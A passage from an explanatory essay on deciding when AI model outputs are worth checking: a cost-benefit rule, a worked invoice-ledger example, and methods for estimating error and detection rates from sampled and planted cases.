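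Fluent writing is weak evidence for the same reason. Models write well whether they are right or wrong, and the BCG graders gave high marks to memos that recommended the wrong brand. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on a version of GPT-4, answered the question about six-square pawns by saying that the king's pawn opening would become less effective. It followed "This is because" with the opening's usual advantages, which don't explain why it would get worse. Sánchez reports that Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of his own results and, in the same confident tone, three false claims about how his study worked. He found the mistakes by going back to the documents.

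Training contributes to models' overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues note that developers have usually penalised answers that hedge, and that training on human feedback can damage a model's calibration. Developers can also train models to express uncertainty. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained this way, which expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers. But users can't know how far to trust a particular model's confidence until they have tested it on their own questions.

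### A rule for checking

Since a user can't check everything, the choice depends on money or time as well as on the chance of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers that a check would catch, *L* the loss from a mistake that gets through, and *C* the cost of the check. A check prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

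Suppose an accountant uses a model to copy amounts from invoices into a ledger. The model gets 4% of invoices wrong, and each uncorrected mistake costs $800. The accountant can either reread the whole invoice or compare the amount with the bank statement, which is quick but misses mistakes where the payment hasn't gone through.

| Check | Cost | Share of mistakes caught | Average loss prevented | Net benefit |
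|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $1 | 60% | $19.20 | $18.20 |
| Reread invoice | $15 | 95% | $30.40 | $15.40 |

Either check is worth doing alone, but the cheap one gives the larger benefit. Only about 1.6% of invoices that pass it are still wrong, so rereading one of them would prevent an average loss of about $12.50, which is less than the $15 it costs. The accountant should therefore use only the bank statement.

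Which checks are worth doing depends on how much a mistake would cost. If a mistake cost $20, even consulting the bank statement wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would save only 48 cents for every dollar spent. If a mistake cost $5,000, the accountant should do both checks. Even a rare mistake can justify an expensive check if it would do enough damage, so knowing that the model is usually right isn't enough to decide whether to check.

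By the same rule, a check is worth doing when the error rate is above *C*/(*d* × *L*). With an $800 loss, that threshold is about 0.2% for the bank statement and 2% for rereading. In both the rule and the threshold, *L* should exclude the cost of correcting a mistake once someone has found it, and *C* should include time wasted on false alarms.

Asking the model whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but *d* may be close to zero if the model repeats the same mistake. A second company's model is a better check, though not an independent one. Sánchez found that six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions. Under the original marking, most of the models failed on 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. Under the revised marking, the figure was 14%. A check that uses different evidence, such as a bank statement or a program that recalculates the total, is less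 likely to repeat the model's error.

### Estimating the error rate from saved cases

The accountant can estimate *p* by choosing 100 past invoices at random and checking each one carefully. Using the failures that engineers save to improve a prompt instead would make the error rate look far too high, because people save a case when something has gone wrong.

If four of the 100 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. The bank statement check is therefore worthwhile, since it only requires an error rate above 0.2%. Whether rereading every invoice is worthwhile on its own remains uncertain, because the 2% threshold lies inside the interval. Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt. Sánchez rechecked 25 answers that his automatic marking had passed and found no mistakes, but noted that up to about 13% of such passes could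 still be wrong.

Sorting the cases by type also helps. Suppose half of the invoices were printed and half handwritten, and all four mistakes were in the handwritten half. The estimated error rate for handwritten invoices is then 8%, and about 3.4% of those that pass the cheap check would still be wrong. Rereading one of these would prevent an average loss of about $25, so both checks are worth doing on handwritten invoices. With so few mistakes, the difference could be luck. If type made no difference, all four would fall in the handwritten half about one time in 17. The accountant might reread the handwritten invoices for now and see whether the pattern continues.

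Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often failed to notice wrong answers. Even so, people often forget to measure *d* and assume that anyone who looks at an answer will notice if it is wrong. One way to measure it is to change some correct entries to wrong ones and mix them in with the rest. If the checker finds 12 out of 20 planted mistakes, *d* is about 60%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Planted mistakes should resemble the ones the model makes, since a misplaced decimal point is easier to see than a plausible amount from the wrong line.

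A single run of the saved cases may also be misleading. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 models used to help with medical assessment, ran each model three times and found that several did excellently on one run and failed completely on another. Repeating the cases shows whether this happens, but it doesn't increase the number of invoices used to calculate the interval.

These estimates go out of date when the model, the prompt or the work changes. Rechecking a few randomly chosen answers each week, including some that would be trusted under the rule, would reveal a rise in errors. It might also keep people from growing careless with a good tool, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment did. When a new model arrives, the whole set needs to be run again. In a passage that Willison reposted in July 2024, Mollick recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost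 do and trying them on each new model. Once a task comes off that list, its error rate still needs to be measured before anyone stops checking the answers.
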